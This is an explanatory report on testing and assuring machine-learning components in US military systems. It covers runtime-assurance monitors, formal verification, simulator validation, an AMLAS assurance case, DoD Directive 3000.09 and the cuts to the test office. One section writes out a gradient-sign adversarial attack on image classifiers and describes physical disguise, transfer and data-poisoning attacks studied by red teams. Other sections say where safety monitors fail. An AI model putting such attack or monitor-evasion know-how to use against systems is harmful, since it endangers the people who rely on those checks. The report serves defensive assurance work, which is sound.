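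The Navy used the tools at an exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time needed to update a model fell from six months to a few days, a cut of 97 per cent. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* says retraining time fell from 12 months to 6 days, and the time to install a model on a vehicle fell from 6 months to 6 days. Domino is one of the suppliers, but its second figure matches the Navy's 97 per cent. Crews can now send a new model to a surfaced vehicle without lifting it out of the water.

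DIU officials also told Bloomberg that the software had halved the time it takes to search the seabed for mines. Missions needed ten fewer sailors and were two days shorter. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that Domino won a further $16.5 million deal in April 2025 and that the project was expanding beyond mines.

These gains are real and directly address distribution shift, since a model six months out of date may be useless against a new type of mine. But the published figures all measure speed or labour, and none measures the share of mines the models find. A search can take half as long because the software is better or because sailors look at fewer images.

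In a separate request, for mine-finding vehicles, DIU said it would prefer ones that classify at least 60 per cent of mines correctly, with a false-alarm probability of no more than 40 per cent. If a search area contains ten mines, a vehicle that just meets the first target will miss four. The second target could limit either the share of harmless objects that the vehicle flags or the share of its alarms that are false. If the vehicle finds six mines in an area with 200 rocks and fish traps, the first reading would allow 80 false alarms and the second only four. A second pass could reduce the missed mines from four to between one and two, but only if its errors were independent of the first pass's, and a mine under silt may be hard to recognise both times.

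Retraining every six days would also produce about 60 versions of a model a year, and each would need checking. Testers can replay stored sonar data through each new version overnight to check whether it still finds the mines that the old one found. That would catch a model that had become worse at finding mines off Hawaii after being retrained on data from the Red Sea. But this test can't show how well the model will work on a seabed that nobody has surveyed, where a vehicle on a long mission may be going.

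The data the vehicles send back may also have gaps. If the sailors who review the images see only the objects the model flagged, the mines it missed will never enter the next set of training data, and each new version may have the same weakness. The Navy could check for this by having sailors examine a random sample of the images in which the model found nothing.

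## What can be done where testing cannot reach?

Engineers can make up for some of the gaps in testing by building in a simple monitor that enforces limits such as a minimum height, proving narrow facts about small networks, rehearsing missions in a simulator, hiring people to try to defeat the system, and continuing to check it in service. These methods work best on exactly stated questions. None of them gives strong evidence that a missile will recognise a ferry, so the case for using a learned classifier depends heavily on whether a person checks its answers.

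### A simple monitor for a complex controller

In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted monitor watches a complex controller and takes over when a safety limit is about to be broken. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the F-16 dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor, flying another jet, repeatedly radioed for a recovery. During the third call, software rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

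In the Simplex architecture, engineers pair a complex controller, which can be a person or a learned policy, with a backup controller that is simple enough to verify. A monitor checks whether the system is still safe, and a switch hands control to the backup when it isn't. Engineers first used this architecture to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The backup doesn't have to do the same job as the complex controller, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. For example, the backup for a dogfighting agent only has to fly the aircraft out of danger.

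The main advantage is that the safety argument doesn't depend on the learned part. Engineers can retrain the policy every month without verifying the monitor and backup again, because neither has changed. They still need to check whether the new policy does its task well.

### Keeping above a minimum height

If an aircraft must stay at least 300 metres above flat ground, the monitor has to switch to the backup before a dive reaches that height, because the aircraft will keep descending while it recovers. The monitor therefore has to work out how much height the recovery will use.

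Let h be the aircraft's height in metres and d its rate of descent in metres a second. The backup rolls the wings level, which takes τ seconds, and then pulls up, which reduces the rate of descent by a metres a second every second. During the recovery, the aircraft loses dτ metres while it rolls and d²/(2a) while it pulls up. It can therefore stay above the limit only if

h ≥ 300 + dτ + d²/(2a)

If τ is 1 second and a is 30, an aircraft descending at 100 metres a second needs 267 metres to recover, and one descending at 200 needs 867. An aircraft at 800 metres descending at 200 metres a second hasn't broken the limit, but it will hit the ground whatever the backup does. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state currently within the limit, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup can keep the aircraft within it.

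The monitor predicts ten times a second where the learned controller's next command will take the aircraft. At a steady descent of 200 metres a second, the aircraft must be at 1,167 metres or higher for the backup to work. At 1,200 metres, the next step would take it to 1,180, so the monitor allows the command. The step after that would take it to 1,160, so at 1,180 the monitor switches to the backup, which levels the aircraft out at 313 metres.

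The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If a damaged wing reduces a from 30 to 20, the recovery uses 1,200 metres and the aircraft hits the ground. Engineers can allow for such damage by switching at 1,500 metres instead, but the learned pilot then loses more than 300 metres of room to manoeuvre in every dive, even when the aircraft is undamaged. Neither switching height would protect an aircraft with a faulty altimeter.

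A gentler design filters commands instead of replacing the controller. If the policy commands a dive that is slightly too steep, the filter allows the steepest dive that is still safe. For aircraft with complicated movements, engineers may not have a simple formula for the safe set, so the monitor simulates the recovery in flight and checks whether it would succeed.

### Limits that nobody can write down

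The height monitor works because instruments measure height and descent, and engineers can write the limit as an inequality. No instrument measures whether a building is a hospital, so a monitor would have to infer that from an image. It would need a classifier with much the same weaknesses as the one it was meant to check.

A second classifier helps little if it shares the first one's weaknesses. If the first misses 5 per cent of hospitals, and the second misses 60 per cent of those, the pair will still miss 3 per cent. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicated learned components are vulnerable to such shared faults, and favours pairing different algorithms or kinds of sensor. That can work well for tasks such as detecting obstacles, which a laser scanner can do without identifying them. It helps less with hospitals, since a hospital and an office block may look alike on every sensor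 a missile carries.

Engineers can list the coordinates of known hospitals and write a limit that blocks any aim point within 500 metres of one. This protects only the hospitals on the list, and the list can be out of date, as the target record for the school in Minab was.

Weapons also need a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually stop and an aircraft can circle, but a missile close to its target can do little except turn away, ditch or destroy itself.

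### The Navy's test of a safety unit

Missiles on test ranges already carry equipment that can end a flight. Traditionally, a person watches the missile's path and sends a radio command to destroy it if it strays, but this doesn't work well beyond the line of sight. A newer onboard unit compares the missile's GPS position with boundaries loaded before launch and gives the command itself. It follows written rules and contains no learned component.

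Programme managers hesitate to use the new unit because a fault in it could delay a whole missile programme. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) proposes developing the unit separately, so that engineers can find faults, redesign it and retest it before any missile depends on it. Agte and Santos work for Navy aviation organisations, and Marzolf is a retired Air Force colonel.

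On 13 September 2025, the team flew the unit in California on a crewed NASA aircraft, which crossed virtual boundaries to imitate a straying missile. The unit ordered termination after boundary crossings and after a simulated loss of GPS, and switched itself off when it passed a set point, as intended. The team received more than 99.99 per cent of the data the unit transmitted. The flight cost less than half as much as similar tests by the usual methods, and the participants got their equipment back.

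This is a sensible way to develop a monitor, and testers could use it for learned seekers too, much as they flew the LRASM missile's sensors on a business jet. But it doesn't reproduce the acceleration and vibration of a missile launch. Agte and colleagues also don't report how many boundaries the aircraft crossed, so nobody can use the trial-counting formula to estimate the unit's reliability. Rules that suit a test range can also be wrong in a war. If a missile destroyed itself whenever it lost GPS for long, an enemy could shoot it down with a jammer. A boundary also can't protect a ferry inside it.

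### What can formal verification prove?

A test shows what a network does with one input. In formal verification, engineers use mathematics to prove something about every input in a range, including those nobody has tried.

Take a tiny network whose input, x, is the brightness of a single pixel. It has two units:

u = max(0, 2x − 0.6)
w = max(0, 1 − x)

It labels the picture "warship" if u + w − 0.65 is above zero. Engineers want to prove that it does so for every x between 0.4 and 0.6. Over that range, u is never below 0.2 and w is never below 0.4, so the score is never below 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.65 = −0.05. This bound is negative, so it neither proves nor disproves the claim. But u and w are lowest at opposite ends of the range, so they can't both be lowest at once. The engineers can therefore split the range at 0.5 and repeat the calculation for each half. This shows that the score is never below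 0.05 in the lower half or 0.15 in the upper half. Both bounds are positive, so the claim is true for all the infinitely many values of x in the range.

Splitting soon takes a lot of computation. Halving the range of every pixel in a 400-pixel image would produce 2⁴⁰⁰ pieces, a number with 121 digits. Verification software avoids most of this work by splitting only where the bounds are too loose, but larger networks and wider ranges still make proofs much harder.

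The method has worked well on a small network for ACAS Xu, which advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The network's inputs are a few measured quantities, such as distance, direction and speed, so engineers can state useful properties exactly. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers proved the network gives no inconsistent alerts in certain regions of its inputs. In other work, researchers found regions where a network for uncrewed aircraft would always advise a weak left turn. Each of the ACAS Xu networks in the best-known proofs has only 300 units.

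Researchers can handle far larger networks if they prove something narrower. Since 2022, an international competition for verification software has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The usual property for an image classifier is local robustness. For one photograph x, engineers try to prove that the label stays the same for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε:

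|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

This rules out some deliberate tampering with that photograph. It doesn't show that the original label was right, and it covers only images almost identical to the original. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof for pixel changes of less than 0.06 is little evidence of how the network will do in rain. Rain changes many pixels by much more than that. Engineers also cannot state the property they most want to prove, because no one can write down the full set of images that show a hospital.

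Proofs about control software are difficult for a different reason, because each action affects the next input. If the uncertainty about an aircraft's position grows by 10 per cent at every step, it will be 117 times as large after 50 steps, and the proof may have to allow for positions the aircraft could never reach. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) judge that formal methods are still limited to small problems and short periods, and are impractical for complex spacecraft control.

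### How engineers check a simulator

In a simulator, engineers can crash a ship a thousand times in a morning. They make the runs more realistic by replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages. Hobbs and colleagues did this with a learned controller that chose where a small satellite should point. The controller had to keep a sensor aimed at a target but at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

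The team ran thousands of tests in a simple simulator, then ten with the controller running on a flight processor connected to a more detailed simulator. Eight more tests added a copy of the satellite's attitude-control board. The processor tests showed that the controller was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and that one calculation was wrong. The team fixed both faults before the controller went into orbit.

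After the flight, they entered the satellite's actual starting conditions into the simulators and compared the results with what had happened. The error in the satellite's orientation was usually below 5 degrees, and the largest differences came as it settled after big turns. This is good evidence for this simulator and this task. But the satellite faced no weather or enemy, and its controller didn't have to interpret images.

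Engineers validate a weapon's simulator by the same kind of comparison, as the Navy is trying to do for LRASM. They should include some live shots not used to adjust the simulator, for the same reason that developers hold back test photographs. Suppose the simulator predicts that a seeker will first detect a ship between 20 and 24 kilometres away in 90 per cent of attacks. If the simulator is right, three or more of eight live detections would fall outside this range only 4 per cent of the time, so that result would be a strong warning. Eight detections inside the range would be less informative, because all eight would fall there 10 per cent of the time even if only 75 per cent of real detections did.

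Live shots seldom include jamming or crowded ports, so engineers need other evidence for those conditions, such as separate measurements of how a jammer affects the seeker. Hawkins and colleagues note that simulators are often poor at handling sensor noise such as stray reflections in a laser scanner.

Engineers can also mix live and virtual equipment, for example by flying a real jet against simulated enemies, as they did with the X-62A. This tests the pilots and software under real aerodynamics without risking a second aircraft. The point at which engineers insert the simulated enemy determines what they test. If they give the software a finished message ("hostile aircraft, 40 kilometres ahead"), they test its tactics but not its ability to recognise the enemy. An artificial radar echo or infrared image tests both, but the result then depends on how realistic the signal is.

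### Attacking the system on purpose

In adversarial testing, a "red team" plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. Someone who has a classifier's parameters can calculate how to alter a picture. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would most increase the penalty L for a wrong answer, and the attacker moves every pixel slightly in that direction:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + ε × sign(∂L/∂xᵢ)

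The change to each pixel is too small to notice, but the changes add up. If a picture has 10,000 pixels and each change moves the score by 0.0005, together they move it by 5, which may easily be enough to change the label from "warship" to "merchant".

An enemy usually can't edit the pixels inside a missile, but it can paint a pattern on a ship. The pattern has to work at many distances and angles and in changing light, and it may also have to fool several sensors. Paint that confuses a camera may have no effect on a laser scanner or on an infrared image of the ship's hot funnel. Attackers who don't have the model's parameters can experiment on a similar model and hope the same trick works on the real one.

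Researchers have demonstrated such attacks since 2014, but mostly in controlled conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled military vehicles in realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with four stages and repeated exercises, so that the red team can improve its methods from one exercise to the next.

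The test vehicles include a driverless ground vehicle with cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). DARPA will give the red team different amounts of information about the systems to find out how much this affects the attacks. The comparison is valuable because it can show whether keeping the systems' parameters secret is a useful defence. Secrecy won't help much if the attacks work almost as well without the parameters.

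Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. A contract notice, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), dates the award to 1 February 2026. Kitware, a software company, says it has a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks. These announcements describe what the teams will try, and DARPA has not yet shown publicly how the vehicles performed under attack.

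Engineers can often train a classifier to resist an attack that has succeeded against it. Even if all of a red team's attacks fail, an enemy with more time or a better idea may still succeed, so red teams should report how long they tried, what they knew and which methods they used.

### Watching the system after it enters service

Every method described so far relies on assumptions that can stop being true once the system is in use. Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to list these assumptions and monitor them. If developers trained a classifier only on daylight photographs, a light meter can switch it off at dusk. Software can also compare new images with the training data, and crews can log mistakes for engineers to review.

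A log can reveal a change quite quickly if people check the system's answers. If a classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of merchant ships, a crew that checks 300 of them should find about 15 mistakes. If engineers investigated whenever the crew found 23 or more, they would have a false alarm about 3 per cent of the time and would catch a doubling of the error rate about 93 per cent of the time. A weapon produces far less information, because a missile in storage generates no data on how well its classifier works.

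The satellite had a more ambitious monitor, a statistical model called a watchdog that uses activity inside the network to predict whether the network is about to perform badly. When Hobbs and colleagues applied it to the flight data, its prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250. Nearly six minutes' warning is impressive, but it comes from one event, in which the satellite was correctly turning away from its target to avoid the Sun. Engineers also can't verify a watchdog as they can a height limit, because it is fitted to data, in this case from a simulator.

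Reusing the same test photographs for each retrained model gradually makes the results less reliable. If 60 versions of a classifier all truly find 90 per cent of warships, and their chance errors are independent, the best of them will score about 92 per cent on a set of 1,000 warship photographs. A team that picks that version will think it has made progress, when the higher score is due to luck. Testers can avoid this by keeping a set of photographs that the developers never see and replacing it regularly.

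### An assurance case for a ship classifier

An assurance case combines these kinds of evidence into one argument. AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building the part of the case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages: set the scope, write the safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. At each stage, engineers write down a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. If they find a problem at a later stage, they revise the earlier ones.

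An example is a classifier that labels pictures from a camera on a patrol ship. It only advises, and an operator checks each label using binoculars, radar and the other vessel's identification signal. The top-level claim is that, in daylight and in the planned patrol area, the classifier's advice leads the crew to treat no more than one in 1,000 merchant ships as a warship.

Testers try the classifier on pictures of 3,000 merchant ships that its developers have never seen, and it wrongly flags 150. They can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 6 per cent. In exercises, operators approve none of 299 planted wrong flags, so testers can be equally confident that operators approve fewer than 1 per cent of them. Together the two limits give

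0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006

or about one merchant ship in 1,700, which is inside the target. Each limit has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so testers can be at least 90 per cent confident in the combined result. As with targeting staff, the planted errors and the workload must be realistic.

The table shows the rest of the case and what happens to each claim if the Navy puts the same classifier in a missile.

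| AMLAS stage | Claim and evidence when it advises a crew | If it guides a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | An operator catches at least 99 per cent of wrong flags. Evidence: 299 planted errors | Lost. Nobody checks the label |
| Requirements | A 6 per cent error rate is acceptable. Evidence: the calculation above | Lost. A wrong flag can cause an attack |
| Data | The photographs represent the ships, weather and camera on patrol. Evidence: an expert review of when and where people took them | Mostly lost. A seeker views ships differently, and an enemy can disguise them |
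| Training | Developers had good reasons for their choice of model and settings. Evidence: their development log | Kept in part. They made those choices for a different task |
| Verification | The error rate is below 6 per cent, and a red team found no easy way to hide a warship from the crew. Evidence: independent tests | Lost for the seeker, though still true of the ship's camera |
| Deployment | The software switches off at dusk, and engineers review the crew's log every month. Evidence: trials at sea | Mostly lost. A missile flies once and has no crew to keep a log |

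### What would the missile need?

Without an operator, the classifier alone would have to meet the target of one mistake per 1,000 merchant ships. It currently makes about 50 per 1,000. Even if engineers improved it enough to meet the target, testers using the trial-counting formula would need a run of 2,995 merchant ships without a mistake to confirm it, all viewed as the missile's seeker would view them.

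Other methods can strengthen parts of the assurance case. Written limits on where the missile may operate can keep it away from a port, and a validated simulator can supply more views of each ship. Testers can also mount the seeker on an aircraft and fly it past real shipping. But the limits don't protect a merchant ship inside the permitted area, a proof of local robustness covers only tiny changes to particular images, and a red team can't guarantee that the enemy has no better disguise. The claim that the classifier can tell a warship from a ferry still depends mainly on realistic tests.

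Civil aviation makes a similar distinction. Its main software standard, DO-178C, has five levels and requires more evidence when a failure would have worse consequences. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) shows how a frozen neural network could meet every requirement at the second-lowest level. At higher levels, engineers must trace the detailed design to the requirements, which they can't do with millions of parameters. They must also test until every part of the code has run. This finds forgotten branches in ordinary software, but a network mostly repeats the same few multiplications and additions, so a single random input can run all of its code. A joint American and European standard for learned components in aircraft is still in development, according to *GURU* (2026).

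AMLAS also has gaps where evidence matters most for a missile. It calls for evidence that the test equipment represents the real system and that any mathematical model matches the network, but doesn't explain how to argue either point. It takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, and is mainly for classifiers and other models that learn from labelled data before they enter service. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to learning by trial and error, using the example of a delivery vehicle. AMLAS's stages are harder to separate in this kind of learning, because the reward function affects which situations the software explores and therefore which data it learns from.

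### Is an assurance case just advocacy?

The main objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. They start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. A long document that looks complete can then make a weak system seem well tested, especially if the decision to buy it had already been made.

This has happened with ordinary aircraft. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger. He blamed this partly on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long.

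The usual reply is that someone independent should try to break the argument. Hawkins and colleagues require a model's verifiers to be independent of its developers, and more so as the possible harm increases. For a low-risk tool, separate test data may be enough. For a dangerous one, the testers may need to belong to a different team or organisation. They should also keep a log showing that the developers never had access to the test data.

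Independent review helps most if it starts before the results come in. If the reviewers of the ship classifier agree in advance that an error rate above 6 per cent means rejection, the sponsor can't quietly accept 8 per cent later. Reviewers also need to be able to run their own tests, because a document that leaves out the winter photographs may contain no sign that they are missing.

The reply is persuasive about honesty, but an independent reviewer can't supply evidence that doesn't exist. If nobody has recorded an enemy's newest frigate through the missile's seeker, the reviewer can only report that, and an official then has to decide whether to field the missile anyway.

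## Who decides that a system is ready to field?

The armed service that buys a weapon normally decides when to field it, and no single official certifies that a learned system is good enough to use. Independent testers report on the weapon but can't veto it, and three senior officials have to approve some autonomous weapons beforehand. These checks have weakened since 2025. DoD has cut the civilian posts in its operational test office by about half, and the White House has ordered an update to the autonomous weapons policy that could shorten testing.

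### From the programme office to the commander

Suppose the Navy wants a missile that searches a stretch of sea for landing craft and attacks any it recognises. A programme office writes the contract, manages the budget and answers for the schedule. It sees the supplier's data before anyone else in government, but a bad test result means delay, so it has a reason to hope testers find no faults.

DoD's research and engineering office oversees the developmental tests, which the contractor and government testers run. An independent Navy agency then runs the operational tests with ordinary crews. By law, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has to approve the operational test plans of every major programme (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2025). A defense secretary can't remove that duty with a memo, but DOT&E's role in smaller and faster programmes depends much more on DoD policy, which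 the secretary can change.

DOT&E's influence comes from its access to tests and its reports to the secretary and Congress. A critical report can embarrass a service without stopping it from fielding a system. The Navy, for example, fielded LRASM 1.1 before the missile's scheduled operational test.

Military lawyers also review whether forces can use the missile lawfully, and a missile that selects its own targets needs approval from senior officials. A commander then decides whether to fire it. She may know things that no tester could, such as when the next ferry is due, but she has little time to study the evidence. She needs to know not only that the missile was approved but under what conditions, such as daylight, calm water and no more than four merchant ships nearby.

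### Which weapons need senior review?

The main policy is DoD Directive 3000.09. DoD first issued it in November 2012 to limit failures that could lead to unintended attacks, according to FAS's *Weapons Autonomy*. DoD reissued it in January 2023.

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. The department also created a working group to support these reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon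 systems* (2023).

Many weapons are exempt from the review, including semi-autonomous ones. Supervised weapons are also exempt if they fire only at equipment, not people, and defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed uncrewed ones. So are weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need. The table applies these rules to six examples.

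| Example | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that attacks any landing craft it recognises in an area | Yes | The software selects the targets |
| Missile that attacks one ship chosen by the crew | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while the crew supervises | No | Local defence against equipment |
| Jammer that chooses its own technique against a radar | No | Non-lethal and non-kinetic, used against equipment |
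| Software that recommends targets to staff | No | A person selects each target |
| Unarmed survey submarine | No | Not a weapon |

These distinctions depend mostly on who selects the target, which is a poor guide to how hard a system is to assure. A missile aimed at one destroyer is exempt, even though it may fly out of contact for half an hour and then hit a ferry instead. But exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's rules on testing and human judgment. A crew that chose the destroyer has also at least decided that attacking it is lawful, while nobody has made that decision about each ship an area-searching missile might find.

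### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It doesn't set a level or require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment in advance by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target. Operators need training, a display they can understand, and clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off.

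The flexibility of the word "appropriate" serves a purpose, because a rule that a person must approve every shot would ban the defensive guns that ships have relied on for decades. But officials can stretch the word to fit almost any weapon.

The value of a commander's judgment depends on the test evidence. For example, she can only guess whether to fire a missile into a crowded strait if nobody has measured how often it mislabels merchant ships.

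The directive therefore requires realistic developmental and operational tests that include adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or request further instructions. If the system changes, including through machine learning, testers must check again that it works as intended and that its safety features still function.

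The directive sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of trials. One programme could run 22 trials without a failure and another 299, and both could call their testing rigorous. The requirement to test against adaptive adversaries is also hard to meet for a jammer, because most of the imitation radars on US ranges don't react to jamming.

### Has DoD replaced the directive?

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required DoD to update the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that officials had 90 days, which would have ended on 3 September if counted from the date of the memorandum. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether DoD has issued a new version since.

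A revision could strengthen or weaken testing. It could, for example, specify what evidence a learned component needs after each retraining, which the 2023 text leaves open. *Just Security* calls for clearer definitions, because people often use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. A small change in definition could determine whether a missile needs senior review.

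In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how DoD would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. His questions covered friendly fire and the safety of civilians in countries that host US forces, according to his office. He had not read the new text and was raising concerns about what a rushed revision might do.

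### The cuts to the operational test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to reduce its civilian workforce. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
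| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

DOT&E lost two-thirds of its posts in a month and had regained about a quarter of the lost posts by January. The cyber programme got back almost all its posts, but the land area, once the largest, still had only about a quarter of its original posts. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) puts the loss at nearly 100 posts, which is more than the total in GAO's table before the cuts.

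DOT&E also reduced the number of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three before the staff cuts to nearly four in January 2026. It would have been almost six if the office had kept all 265 programmes. These are rough averages, because the posts include administrative staff and leave out military officers.

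The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented problems. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

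GAO found that the order streamlined some processes. GAO's evidence of harm comes largely from interviews with staff who had lost colleagues in the cuts, and it doesn't include a weapon that failed as a result. But such a case would be hard to find so soon, because the main danger is that fewer people are looking for faults. An officer who knows ship engines may also miss a weakness in a classifier that a machine-learning specialist would have spotted.

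Fast-track programmes may be the worst affected. In fiscal 2024 DOT&E received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Two years later, its officers worried that the services could use the fast route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. (Live-fire tests measure how much damage a weapon does and how well equipment survives attack.) GAO suggested that Congress consider whether DOT&E needs an explicit duty to oversee such programmes.

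Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth that called the decision "costly and reckless" and said DoD had provided no analysis to justify it. By June 2026, after the cuts, DOT&E was analysing its staffing and workload in response to questions from Congress.

### Testing rules for slower weapons

Many of DoD's testing policies still suit weapons that change slowly, so restoring the old posts would not be enough. In December 2025 GAO checked those policies for practices that leading companies follow: involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using digital twins, and getting regular feedback from users. The policies for DoD's major programmes and its fast-track route, which together account for most spending on weapons, largely lacked all four.

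Each practice would help with learned components. If testers join before DoD signs a contract, they can insist on access to the training data and software. The Navy did not have access to the software in its Orca submarine. Repeated testing also suits a model that engineers retrain every month, because one large test at the end can cover only one version.

GAO made 13 recommendations. DoD and the services agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Army agreed with all three of its recommendations, and the Air Force partly agreed with its three. The Navy rejected a requirement for test plans to include agreements on continuing user feedback. It said it would recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to meetings.

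GAO listed all 13 recommendations as open in March 2026. The Air Force and the central testing offices planned to revise their policies by the end of 2026, and the Army by the end of 2027. DoD expected to finish updating its acquisition policies by January 2028. Project AMMO achieved a rate of one new model every six days for mine-hunting software. At that rate, engineers could produce more than 100 versions before January 2028.

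In a November 2025 memo, Hegseth told DoD to modernise test ranges and laboratories, streamline requirements and reduce test oversight. Better ranges and simpler paperwork could speed up testing without losing evidence. Reducing oversight also saves time, but it leaves fewer independent people to check the results. GAO had already sent its draft to DoD and did not assess the memo.

### What GAO found in ten AI projects

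Besides its testing rules, DoD has six tenets for "responsible AI", issued in a 2021 memo. They cover governance, troops' trust in AI, development and purchasing, requirements, a wider network of shared tools and partners, and the workforce, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon reaches important waypoint in long journey toward adopting ‘responsible AI’*. A plan published in 2022 turned them into specific tasks. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who led GAO's review, told NPR. The tenets gain some force from Directive 3000.09, which requires AI in weapons to be consistent with DoD's ethical principles and the 2022 plan.

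For its October 2026 report, GAO surveyed ten DoD organisations about one AI project each, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. KJZZ reports that officials on six projects had identified risks in using them in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding.

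Any honest team should find risks in a targeting tool, so the six reports of risk are not necessarily bad news. The other four teams may have looked less hard or been at an earlier stage. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a team that has not planned how to collect errors may not notice when its test results no longer apply.

GAO did not pick the ten projects at random from the more than 300, so its results can't show how common these problems are. Even in a random sample, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 9 to 61 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. The answers also came from people building the systems, and the survey did not test how well the systems worked.

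GAO's evidence on the central office is firmer because it is based on counts. In February 2026, only three of the ten authorised posts in DoD's Responsible AI Division were filled. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four organisations said they had faced problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased.

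The division belongs to the chief digital and AI office, which DoD moved under its chief technology officer. Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, said the move lets the office concentrate on delivering AI quickly, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). But officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the reorganisation. DoD agreed to address the staffing and to write a charter for the council but had done neither by 22 October.

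### Is delay more dangerous than a hidden fault?

DoD's leaders argue that slow approval endangers troops. In September Hegseth said that war was changing faster than the Pentagon's procedures for supporting it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. An enemy may also be more willing to attack a force whose best weapons are still in testing.

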